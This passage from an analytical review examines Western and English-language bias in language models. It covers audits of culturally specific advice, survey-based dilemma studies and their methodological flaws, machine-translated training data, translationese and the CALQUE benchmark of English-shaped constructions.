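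The doubt is most serious for studies that ask a model for its own values. Almost no users want to know how important God is to GPT-4o, so the answer matters only if it predicts something else. The doubt is less serious for the study of everyday norms. A visitor to Algiers may well ask whether people there mind someone eating on the bus, and the answer they need is close to the estimate Eriksson and colleagues asked for.

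## Audits of advice and other open-ended answers

Fact quizzes and rating scales do not capture the assumptions in a long answer, such as advice about a family quarrel, so some researchers read or score whole answers. These audits are the most direct evidence on whether models interpret local life through English-speaking norms, although their methods are less settled than those of the knowledge tests.

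### Indonesian words, English diagnosis

Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT about a family dispute. ChatGPT replied in perfect Indonesian that he should put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian about education, responsibility, well-being and several Indonesian terms that are hard to translate.

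One of the terms was *malu*, which translators often render as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked them to define the word, but all three treated malu as a private emotion when he only used it in describing a situation. A typical answer called it a normal reaction, to be managed through self-reflection and building confidence.

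This contrast is the most useful part of the study, because the models evidently had the knowledge but did not apply it. The lack of a stated country probably doesn't explain this, since nearly everyone who writes in Indonesian lives in Indonesia. Perhaps the models retrieve the local meaning only when someone asks for a definition, or perhaps they interpret the situation using an English concept of shame. It might be possible to distinguish these explanations by asking the models to answer as an Indonesian elder would and seeing whether the diagnosis changed, but Barkin does not report such a test.

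Answers about education (*pendidikan*) focused on individual development, critical thinking and preparation for work, and largely left out ethical discipline, which Indonesian schooling has traditionally stressed. Barkin also asked about *gotong royong*, a tradition of communal mutual help, but his article does not describe the answers. He calls the pattern "epistemological persistence", meaning that a model keeps the same worldview when it changes language. The term comes from the title of his journal article in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, which a University of Puget Sound news item summarises.

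A reader with Barkin's background can notice things that no answer key would contain. Most automatic markers would have passed the answer about malu because it was grammatical and sensible. But one reader can't establish how common the problem is. Barkin's article gives no counts, and he already knew what to look for from his friend's story. He also compares the answers with scholars' accounts of Indonesia rather than with the advice Indonesians give. A columnist in Jakarta might well tell a shy reader to build confidence, and an education official there might talk mostly about skills and jobs. The case would be much stronger if several Indonesian readers found the same difference without knowing whether a model or a local counsellor had written each answer.

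### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026), Jeripity Venkata tried to measure the bias by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas that each ended "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman wants to keep her career, but her husband and both families expect her to run the household. In another, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, but their ageing parents need support. In a third, someone has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and their family thinks seeing a therapist would bring shame.

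The design has four conditions, which vary the language and the country cue separately:

- English, with no country named
- the local language, with no country named
- the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- English, with the same sentence

Only the American baseline used the first condition. The other nine countries got the remaining three, which made 840 answers in all.

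Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a baseline taken from the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the baseline. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

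The study reports the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), and a reversal only for Japan (−0.43). It concludes that the models give Western advice to people in collectivist societies but treat Japanese people according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. The table compares the advice scores with the yardsticks, both averaged over the ten dilemmas. Because of rounding, some gaps differ from the published ones by a few hundredths.

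| Country | Survey yardstick | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.20 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.71 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

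India's gap is only the fifth largest. More importantly, the advice to Indians averaged 3.04, which is balanced on the judges' scale. The advice to Japanese users was more individualist, at 3.68, but Japan's gap is negative because its yardstick is the highest in the study. Even the American baseline was 0.65 points more individualist than the American yardstick, so if the yardstick is right, the models' default advice isn't typical of Americans either.

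The Nigerian result also has a problem, because the study used English as Nigeria's local language. A third of the Nigerian answers therefore came from prompts that were identical to the American baseline and gave no sign that the user was Nigerian. These answers scored 4.17, and naming Nigeria lowered the score to about 3.8. Reassuringly, the judges knew which country each user supposedly came from but gave the American answers to the identical prompts almost the same score (4.23).

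#### Language and country in the prompt

Naming the country affected the advice more than changing the language did. In the local languages, a country cue lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. The score fell from 3.95 to 3.50 for China and from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico, but rose slightly for Brazil. In Hindi, the advice scored 3.15 even without a cue, far below the 4.23 for English. The balance between family and self shifted for India, China and Mexico, so the models did more than swap in local names and dishes. This suggests that part of the framing problem is a default that a cue can change.

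When the prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. Jeripity Venkata relies heavily on this difference, describing Claude as more deferential to culture when it reads a local language. But both shifts are small for a five-point scale. The study corrects its main result for testing three models at once, and the same correction would make Gemini's shift non-significant and Claude's borderline. GPT-5.4's shift, +0.09, was not significant, though it was not much smaller than Gemini's. Google Translate translated all the prompts, so some of these differences may come from awkward wording in the prompts.

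#### The judges and the yardstick

The two judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. Averaging 90 answers per country removes much of the random disagreement but not a bias that both judges share, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges' training may have given them one. No person from any of the ten countries rated the answers. The study has a single author, and only GPT-4o checked which survey question fits which dilemma. It disagreed with three of the ten pairings.

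The survey comparison is a much bigger problem. The study gives a number and a label for each survey question it used, but most of the labels do not match the questions with those numbers in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | The study's label | What the numbered question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Women's career after marriage | Gender roles (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
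| Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Therapy, religious event or career | Religion (Q6) | How important religion is in life |

The mistake could be in the numbers alone, but the values suggest otherwise. China has the lowest possible score on "authority" and Mexico the highest. That pattern fits trust in government, which is unusually high in Chinese surveys. If the labels are wrong, the study compared advice about working wives with confidence in universities, and its largest gap (+1.85, on that dilemma) is not evidence about local views of working wives. The questionnaire has better items, such as whether children suffer when a mother works for pay and whether adult children must provide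 long-term care for their parents.

The rescaling also looks wrong. Jeripity Venkata says a yardstick of 1.00 or 5.00 means a country's average falls at the very end of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent in China to have given the same extreme answer. Americans' answers on confidence in government in the World Values Survey average about 2.9 out of 4. The study's stated formula converts that to 3.6, but its table lists 4.10. The calculation seems more likely to have stretched the differences between countries so that the lowest average became 1 and the highest became 5.

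Even with the correct survey items, a national average of 3 on a question about religion and a judge's score of 3 for a piece of advice would have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other would have no clear meaning. Neither the +0.76 figure nor the country rankings based on it can therefore be used to measure bias.

The advice scores are informative even without the yardstick. They averaged 3.8 but varied by topic. Adding the published gaps back to the yardsticks gives about 4.3 for women's careers and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The study describes the advice about managers as deferential, but a score of 3.1 is balanced.

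Part of the individualist lean comes from the dilemmas themselves. The married woman says she does not want to give up her career, and the student who wants to leave a degree course is failing and feels suffocated. An adviser who sides with either of them will look individualist. In the dilemma about therapy, the user's doctor has already recommended it, and a good adviser in Lagos would probably agree.

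### Local settings and answer quality

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice without any cultural content. The requests covered topics such as health, business and education, and were based on real English conversations with chatbots. Five small or mid-sized open models answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Another model, Command A, scored the answers out of 5.

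Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in the other three languages. The judge might have been marking those languages down, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, which is good evidence that the Hindi answers really were worse. The questions all came from English conversations, so the test measures how well the models answer English speakers' questions in Hindi. Questions from Hindi speakers might give a different result.

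Jain and Chopra translated every answer into English and had the judge assign it to one of six cultures, such as Indian, African or English/Western. The judge usually picked the culture associated with the original language. A Hindi question about starting a business apparently gets an answer set in India, even though the question doesn't mention India.

The apparent conflict with Barkin, who found that models kept the same worldview in Indonesian, may come from how the answers were labelled. The judge had to choose one of the six labels for every answer, and a reference to rupees or a traditional remedy might have been enough to settle the choice. An answer can be full of Indian details and still recommend what an American self-help book would. The experiment shows that language changes the setting of an answer, but it did not compare the diagnoses or remedies. Local detail doesn't always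 increase with the local language, either. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models writing short texts about people from named countries tended to show stronger cultural awareness in English.

### Which cultures an answer mentions

Open-ended questions about values have no local fact to get wrong. Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026), in *WorldView-Bench*, therefore measured how evenly a model draws on different cultures. They used 175 questions, such as whether individual expression should come before society's expectations, and had GPT-4o find the cultural references in each answer and sort them into eight groups. The groups include Western, Islamic, African and Indigenous, plus one for everything else. If p is a group's share of the references, the score is

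S = −Σ p log p / log 8

Scores range from 0 per cent, when all of an answer's references belong to one group, to 100 per cent, when they are divided equally among all eight groups. With ordinary prompting, the average was 13 per cent. A single answer with 12 Western references and one Islamic reference would score about the same.

An instruction to consider many worldviews raised the score to 26 per cent. A system reached 94 per cent by having several copies of a model each represent one culture and another copy combine their answers. The design nearly guarantees that result, because the system collects a contribution from every culture. The score does not show that the African contribution is accurate or that the combined answer is useful.

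The measure also depends on what counts as Western. Mushtaq and colleagues describe the Western perspective as emphasising individualism, rationalism, democracy and human rights, so a reference to human rights by a lawyer in Lahore could count as Western. The low baseline still shows how narrow a model's examples are when nobody asks for variety. But a perfectly even answer would suit few users. Someone in Jakarta with a family problem needs to hear about Indonesian families, and perspectives from seven other civilisations would mostly be a distraction.

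In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) examined a model's metaphors for signs of a worldview. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five concepts: death, time, success, family and freedom. They did this for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and also with no culture named. The model wrote 20 metaphors in English for each combination, 600 in total. They instructed it to avoid clichés and stereotypes.

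Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the image of a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. Most of those for China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The metaphors for success in India were more varied, and included stepwells, handwoven textiles and musical training. Naming a culture often made the metaphors more alike, just as a country cue made stories more alike.

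Chang and colleagues conclude that models often act as "cultural translators", which express a dominant framework in local terms. The metaphors don't support that conclusion very well. The clay pot comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and the falling leaf from an old Chinese idiom, so neither is an American idea in local terms. The model has real local knowledge here, but it either has very little or uses only the best-known example.

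To test for a Western default, they converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether the metaphors with no named culture were closer to the American ones than to those of each other country. These metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones in 6 of 20 comparisons and closer to another country's in 2 (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom). The other 12 showed no clear difference. For this one model, the results give evidence of a modest lean toward the United States on time and death, but none of a lean on family.

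### Whether advice should match local opinion

The dilemma audit treats distance from local opinion as an error. Two years earlier, *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024) also connected appropriate advice with the values of the user's country. But even if a survey with the right questions found that most people in the newly married woman's country would want her to stay at home, it isn't obvious that a model should tell her to.

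The first argument for cultural fit is that every model has defaults. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) argues that if one model serves a hundred countries, people in all of them get a single population's moral assumptions. Advice also has to work where the user lives. If the woman's mother-in-law owns the house and looks after the children, an open break would hurt her far more than an adviser from elsewhere might assume. According to the University of Puget Sound account of Barkin's study, individualist guidance could alienate users from their own communities.

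Barkin adds that users may not notice the foreign assumptions. He cites research on Muslims in northern Nigeria who watched Bollywood films and reinterpreted them to fit Islamic values. He argues that they could do this because they knew the films were foreign. A chatbot that answers sympathetically in the user's own language gives no sign that its assumptions come from elsewhere.

The main objection to moving the advice toward the national average is that the average includes the views of the husband and both families. The woman already knows their view, because it is the reason she is asking, and the change would favor it over hers. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the more general point that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. People who disagree with those around them may also have more reason than most to ask a chatbot in private.

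Averages hide much disagreement even on less personal matters. In Australia, 57 per cent of respondents told the World Values Survey that greater respect for authority would be a good thing, 30 per cent did not mind, and 11 per cent thought it would be bad. Knowing that a user is Australian does not reveal which view they hold.

Researchers who adapt models to particular countries recognise the danger. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) warns that national averages can obscure internal minorities, and its method dampens extreme preferences so that harmful content isn't accepted as "representative". *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects that sorting people by nationality or language turns culture into static stereotypes. The repeated clay pots are a harmless example of a stereotype, but a model that assumed every Indian wife wants to please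 her in-laws would do more damage.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) asks people and models directly to choose between following the culture and allowing a personal preference. It measures agreement in more than one way, and the measures can give different results. Suppose 60 per cent of people would follow the custom in some situation. A model that always recommends the custom matches the majority, but its rate is 40 percentage points too high, and it never gives the answer that four in ten people prefer. A model that recommended the custom at random in six conversations out of ten would be fairer to the population, but it wouldn't help individuals much because it would often recommend the custom to the wrong person.

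Local opinion therefore seems more useful as information than as a target for the model to match. The woman needs to know how her in-laws are likely to react, which compromises families like hers accept, and what she might lose by refusing. She can then choose between the remedies according to her own aims. This would address much of Barkin's complaint, because the reply would treat the quarrel as happening within a household, without assuming that she should give in.

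A middle position is to lay out several local views and let the user weigh them. For the married woman, these might include the views of an older relative, a wife nearby who kept her job, and a couple who agreed on part-time work. This would show her that people in her own society disagree, which neither a national average nor a generic American reply does. It differs from the mixture that scores well on WorldView-Bench because all the views come from people who live with the same customs.

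This approach requires more local knowledge than simple advice does. If a model underestimates differences between societies and gives nearly identical answers when it imitates different people from one country, it may invent the variety or repeat well-known stereotypes. Someone also has to decide which views to include. The model should not present "therapy is shameful" to the person with severe anxiety as an equally good option, even if many neighbours believe it. Basic rights and protection from harm could set a minimum standard, though some critics consider even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights too Western to be neutral.

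Leaving the choice to the user isn't neutral either. In the dilemma audit, the models scored highest on supporting personal autonomy, at about 4.6 out of 5, and an answer that lists the options and leaves the decision to the woman would probably score high on this too. Her husband's parents, who think the family should decide together, could read a balanced list and still feel that the chatbot had taken her side.

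## Translated training text and English patterns in the output

The text a model learned from is a likely source of the assumptions in its advice. Most of that text is English, and much of the text in smaller languages, such as Yiddish and Maltese, was machine-translated from English.

### How much of the text is English

The makers of the leading commercial models don't publish what they train on, so the figures come from open models and research projects. English made up 89.7 per cent of the training text for Meta's Llama 2, according to *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of models for Southeast Asia. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta declared only 8 per cent of the later Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens to be non-English.

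*MrBERT* (2026), a model that analyses text instead of writing it, comes with exact counts.

| Language | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,121 | 67.4 |
| Spanish | 524 | 8.6 |
| German | 174 | 2.9 |
| Polish | 44 | 0.7 |
| Basque | 7.0 | 0.11 |
| Welsh | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| Irish | 0.64 | 0.010 |

The model's training data contained about 6,500 tokens of English for every token of Irish, and seven times as much Basque as Welsh, so the amount of available text varies considerably even among small languages. Languages with many speakers can also be poorly represented. *TokEval* (2026) used an experimental mix that imitates the imbalance of real collections, with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

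Part of the imbalance goes back to the source. Common Crawl, whose free archive of web pages is the starting point for many of these collections, acknowledged in 2024 that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Developers can correct for this by drawing more heavily on small languages. *Equity with Efficiency* used a common formula:

p(L) ∝ |L|^(1/τ)

Here p(L) is the chance of drawing text from language L, |L| is the number of words available in it, and τ is the temperature, which makes the shares more even as it rises. At τ = 1, each language is drawn in proportion to its available text. The study used τ = 1.21, which lowered English from 94.3 per cent of its mix to 89.7. If a language has a thousandth as much text as English, this setting gives it one word for every 300 English ones. But drawing more often on a small collection soon means repeating the same pages, which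 adds no information about, for example, a wedding custom that those pages don't mention.

### How translated text gets in

The non-English share also overstates how much speakers of other languages wrote. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from web pages dated 2017 to 2020 and grouped them into sets of translations. Translation quality was lower in sets with more languages, falling from an automatic score of 74.5 for two languages to 68.3 for eight or more, which suggests machine translation. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text belonged to sets of 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text.

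Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages was machine translated. They inferred this from the pattern and could not calculate the share of translated sentences for the 36 smallest languages. The crawls are also old, and translation software and the amount of machine-written text have both changed since.

Their findings about topics bear more directly on worldviews. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by subject. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 per cent of the sentences that existed in two languages, but 40.1 per cent of those in eight or more. The researchers looked up 100 of these and found that most came from low-quality articles about being taken more seriously at work, deciding to be happy, or what a new boat owner should know. The English versions showed no sign of being translations. Someone had apparently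 written them in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising money.

The English text that spreads most widely into other languages includes a lot of self-help. A model could learn from the translations how advice in Swahili usually sounds, and then give that kind of advice fluently to someone in Mombasa. This would explain some of the advice audits' findings, but nobody has traced a piece of advice back to this text, and 100 sentences are a small sample.

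*MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the pages labelled as Yiddish, a low-resource language, in mC4, a widely used collection of web text in 101 languages. Only 42.2 per cent came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8 per cent looked machine-translated, mostly because their web addresses showed that they belonged to one of many automatic versions of the same site, and 21.9 per cent were in Hebrew, which shares the script. A developer who counted all the pages labelled as Yiddish would think mC4 contained more than twice as much Yiddish as it does.

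Translated text can also enter training data through Wikipedia. In a small edition, a few people with translation software can write more than everyone else, and there may be too few fluent readers to correct them. The effect on a model could be large, since *FineWeb2* found that Wikipedia and the Bible supply almost all the web text in many smaller languages. But a small edition can still be reliable. Katz and colleagues counted the Yiddish Wikipedia among their trustworthy sources, although it supplied fewer than 3 million of the 915 million words they collected. Most of the remaining words came from digitised books.

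Developers also translate training text on purpose. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) released 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from the same 155 million English web documents. The Maltese portion is 182 times as large as the biggest comparable collection of native web text, and the Irish portion is 153 times as large. If a developer simply combined the two Maltese collections, about half a per cent of the text would come from the native one, and the Yiddish audit suggests that some of that may also be machine-translated. Native speakers rated sample translations in seven languages, but not in Maltese or Irish.

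The examples that teach a model how to answer are often translations too. Guo and colleagues looked for open datasets of instructions and answers originally written in French or Chinese, and found none for French and only a few for Chinese. The multilingual collection Aya does contain native French examples, but only 958 were left after the researchers removed short answers.

### What translation can bring

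Translation can give a model general facts, practice in following an argument, and vocabulary for subjects that speakers seldom discuss online. Few people may have written about photosynthesis in Maltese, for example, but a translated page on it is still correct. According to *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), several earlier studies found that models trained on machine-translated text did about as well on standard tests as models trained on native text. But many standard tests are translations from English, and Idahl and colleagues found that the questions tend to resemble the translated documents in their study more than the native ones.

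Translation can't supply a topic that nobody wrote about in English, and Chen and colleagues found English evidence for very few of their non-English questions. For example, translating every English page into Malay would not teach a model how many times mourners strike a gong in a particular part of Borneo. Idahl and colleagues add that their source is weighted towards factual, formal prose over oral, dialectal and local text, which contains much local knowledge.

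English pages do cover Malta, but often for visitors. A travel guide translated into Maltese would describe a village festival as an attraction and give directions from the airport. The facts might be right, but no Maltese writer would choose them for a Maltese reader. Translation could thus contribute to two of the possible causes of foreign-sounding answers, by leaving out local facts and by describing the rest from an outsider's perspective.

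### Translationese

Translated text differs from text written directly in a language, even when every sentence is correct. Linguists call these differences translationese. Some come from the work of translating, such as a habit of spelling out connections that the original left implicit. Others come from interference, in which patterns of the source language carry over into the translation.

Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, showed that a simple program can detect both. They took speeches from the European Parliament, half originally in English and half translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and cut them into 2,000 passages of roughly 2,000 words each. They counted how often each of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore", appeared in each passage. They left out content words so that the program couldn't identify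 a Finnish speech by its mentions of Finland. A statistical classifier then learned how much weight to give each word.

The classifier distinguished translated passages from original ones 96.7 per cent of the time, and identified which of five languages a passage had been translated from 92.7 per cent of the time. Translations used "therefore" almost twice as often as original speeches and "moreover" more than four times as often, but "he" less than half as often. Translations from French used "of" especially often. When the researchers trained the classifier on translations from one Romance language and tested it on translations from another, it was right in 84.5 to 91.5 per cent of cases. When they paired Finnish with another language, it was usually right in only about 60 per cent of cases, because much of what it had learned was specific to the source language.

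Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they pick up word frequencies that few readers would notice, such as the overuse of "of" in a speech. A model trained on enough translated French would learn to write like a translator, even if no one intended it.

Translated text is harder to detect in languages where native text is scarce. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) extends the work to Swahili and Afrikaans, but its human examples in those languages are themselves translations. A detector trained on them learns to distinguish machine translation from human translation, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a Swahili speaker originally wrote a page.

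### I play of the cello

*I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of English patterns in other languages. It introduces a dataset called CALQUE, after the linguists' word for an overly literal translation. The dataset covers constructions for body parts, everyday activities and the senses in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. Each meaning appears in four versions, as in this example.

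| | Built the English way | Built the French way |
|---|---|---|
| In English | I play the cello | I play of the cello |
| In French | Je joue le violoncelle | Je joue du violoncelle |

A model fluent in both languages should prefer "I play the cello" in English and "Je joue du violoncelle" in French. If English has influenced its French, it may prefer "Je joue le violoncelle", which French speakers reject. The researchers kept only the pairs in which native speakers preferred the native construction, then tested 39 models on the remaining 5,583 pairs.

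The models did not write anything. The researchers calculated how probable each model considered each sentence, using a score called SLOR:

SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log p_uni(S)) / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability the model gives to sentence S, p_uni(S) is the probability of drawing the same words at random according to how common they are, and |S| is the number of tokens. Subtracting the second term keeps a sentence from scoring lower just because it contains a rare word such as "violoncelle", and dividing by |S| corrects for sentence length. A model fails on a pair if the foreign construction gets the higher score. Choosing at random would give a failure rate of 50 per cent.

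The table shows the percentage of failures for four models without chat training. The first three are general multilingual models, and Swallow is an English-based model with further training on Japanese.

| Model | English | French | German | Chinese | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.1 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 43.0 | 45.9 | 57.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 7.5 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 49.9 | 61.0 |
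| EuroLLM 22B | 6.4 | 21.8 | 45.9 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 51.1 | 59.6 |
| Swallow 13B | 6.2 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 72.6 |

In Portuguese, all four models preferred the English construction more often than not. All 28 models that Nakai and colleagues class as English-centric scored "Eu lavei meu rosto" ("I washed my face") above "Eu lavei o rosto" ("I washed the face"), which both annotators preferred. Model size made little difference. The English-centric models also tended to do well or badly on the same pairs. The correlations among them were 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between them and models built for other languages. This suggests that the cause is something they share, such as their training text.

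#### How much the failure rates mean

The English pairs are easier. Nakai and colleagues report that native speakers strongly preferred the native construction in 86 per cent of the English pairs, but in only 61 per cent of the main pairs in the other languages. For example, "I play of the cello" is plainly wrong, while "Eu lavei meu rosto" is only less preferred. The raw percentages therefore exaggerate the English advantage, but it is real, since it remained when the researchers looked only at strong preferences.

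The score can also count a failure where a user would see none. In Japanese, the natural way to say "I scratched my back" leaves out both "I" and "my". The version that follows English includes both words, and all 28 English-centric models gave it the higher score.

| Japanese sentence | log p | log p_uni | Tokens | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural version | −16 | −28 | 4 | 3.0 |
| English-shaped version | −20 | −48 | 8 | 3.5 |

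In this example, the model assigns the natural sentence about 55 times the probability of the longer one (e^4), so it would write the natural one far more often. It still fails the test because the extra words in the longer sentence are easy to predict and raise its average score per token. The researchers' second score, used as a check, also divides by length, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Length may explain part of the Japanese and Chinese results, but it can't explain the Portuguese one, where both versions have four words.

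The scores for chat models look even less reliable. Gemma 4 12B failed on 6.2 per cent of the English pairs without chat training and on 52.8 per cent with it. Chatbots in ordinary use don't write phrases like "I play of the cello" half the time, so the more likely reason for the increase is that chat training changes how a model rates bare sentences outside a conversation.

#### The Japanese control

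A high failure rate in Japanese might only mean that a model has poor Japanese and accepts any odd construction, not just those modeled on English. To test this, Nakai and colleagues also wrote Japanese sentences modeled on German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese constructions, and compared each with the natural Japanese sentence and the one modeled on English. They used only cases in which the natural sentence was strongly preferable to both of the others.

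The models generally rejected sentences with English-like constructions less firmly than sentences with other foreign constructions. This is the study's best evidence for an influence of English in particular, because weak Japanese alone should cause equal trouble with all the foreign constructions.

GPT-5.1 drafted many of the English-shaped sentences, which people then corrected, while a person wrote from scratch the ones modelled on the other languages. Language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text, so the drafting may explain some of the difference. Repeating the comparison with sentences written entirely by people, and in a language besides Japanese, would test whether it does.

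### English patterns in longer texts

CALQUE measures preferences between single sentences, whereas Guo and colleagues studied the text that models write. They asked six open models from 2024 to describe 3,722 subjects in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with human-written Wikipedia articles on the same subjects in each language.

The vocabulary score measures how far a model's word frequencies differ from those in human writing, so a higher score means less similar. In English, two sets of human texts differed by 23.1, and the best model was almost as close to human writing, at 23.3. In French, the difference was 24.3 between human texts and 28.7 for the best model. In Chinese, the figures were 25.9 and 33.3.

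They also compared sentence structure. The table shows how often three patterns common in English appeared per 40,000 word sequences.

| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1 in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

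Llama used all three patterns more than five times as often as Chinese writers did. Guo and colleagues also say that its Chinese sentence structures were closer to human English than to human Chinese. However, they base this on a plot that reduces many measurements to two dimensions, which can distort distances, and for two of the three patterns Llama's count is much closer to the human Chinese count than to the human English one. The models' sentence structure also differed greatly from that of human texts in English, so part of the gap in Chinese reflects how models write in any language.

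They then tested whether later training could reduce the English patterns. They took Chinese answers written by people, translated them into English and back to make clumsier versions, and trained two models to prefer the originals. Before the training, Llama 3.1 ended a school essay about a table-tennis contest with the passive "the winner was announced", which is normal in English but stiff in Chinese. Afterwards, it wrote that the fastest player won. On a set of general questions, the distance between its sentence structure and that of Chinese writers fell from 12.2 to 9.4, while its vocabulary barely changed. Training on translated text probably helps to create English patterns, since training on native answers reduced them, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

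Neither study covers a low-resource language. Guo and colleagues argue that natural wording shouldn't be a priority for such languages until models reach a basic level of competence, but results for Yiddish suggest the problem already matters. Yiddish is a Germanic language with many everyday words from Hebrew and Aramaic. These made up 10.2 per cent of the words on web pages from genuine Yiddish sources, but 3.6 per cent on machine-translated pages. When Katz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 translate 5,287 English sentences into Yiddish, such words made up 1.6 per cent of its content words, against 6.2 per cent in the Yiddish originals. Their own model, which they trained further on native text, reached 4.7 per cent.

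The machine-translated pages had about a third of the expected Hebrew-origin words, and Llama's output had about a quarter. This fits the idea that Llama learned its Yiddish partly from bad translations. But Meta hasn't said which Yiddish pages it used, and translating from English may itself push a model toward Germanic words. A standard automatic score for translation quality barely reflected the loss, so a developer relying on it would miss the problem.

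### From wording to worldview

English patterns in a model's sentences don't necessarily reflect English-speaking assumptions. An unnecessary "my" in the Chinese for "I brushed my teeth" follows English grammar without implying an English-speaking worldview, and a clumsy Yiddish sentence can describe a mourning custom correctly. The advice Barkin's friend received was in idiomatic Indonesian, but its diagnosis of the family quarrel didn't reflect Indonesian assumptions.

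A model can have more local knowledge than another and still write less like a local. On a large set of exam questions in Chinese, Qwen2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 80 per cent correctly and Llama 3.1 only 55 per cent. Yet in Guo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2's sentence structure was twice as far from that of Chinese writers as Llama 3.1's. They suspect that Qwen2 learned from more machine-written text. A Chinese user who judged the two models by their style would therefore trust the less accurate one. Sentence structure and meaning may also be separate inside models, since *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found that models usually determine word order before word meaning when they translate.

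Foreign wording and missing local knowledge may still occur together, because both can come from a shortage of native text. Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on native Norwegian did better at both completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. A Norwegian newspaper contains both Norwegian idioms and news about Norway, which a translated American website lacks. Prose that follows English patterns is therefore a reason to suspect that a model was trained on little text by local writers, but it isn't evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

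The two are hardest to separate where a word carries the idea. If a model replaces *malu* with a word for private embarrassment, it changes how the sentence describes the person. In the Yiddish results, Llama unexpectedly kept the Hebrew-origin words that outsiders associate with Jewish life, such as those for "Torah" and "rebbe", and lost ordinary ones such as "perhaps" and "almost". Its Yiddish therefore had well-known cultural references, like the clay pots in the metaphors for India, but lacked everyday words.

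None of these studies scored the same answers for both wording and content. A future study could take advice that local readers find foreign, have local editors rewrite half of it in natural prose without changing the recommendations, and show both halves to new readers. If the rewritten half passed as local, training models to write more naturally would make foreign assumptions harder to notice.

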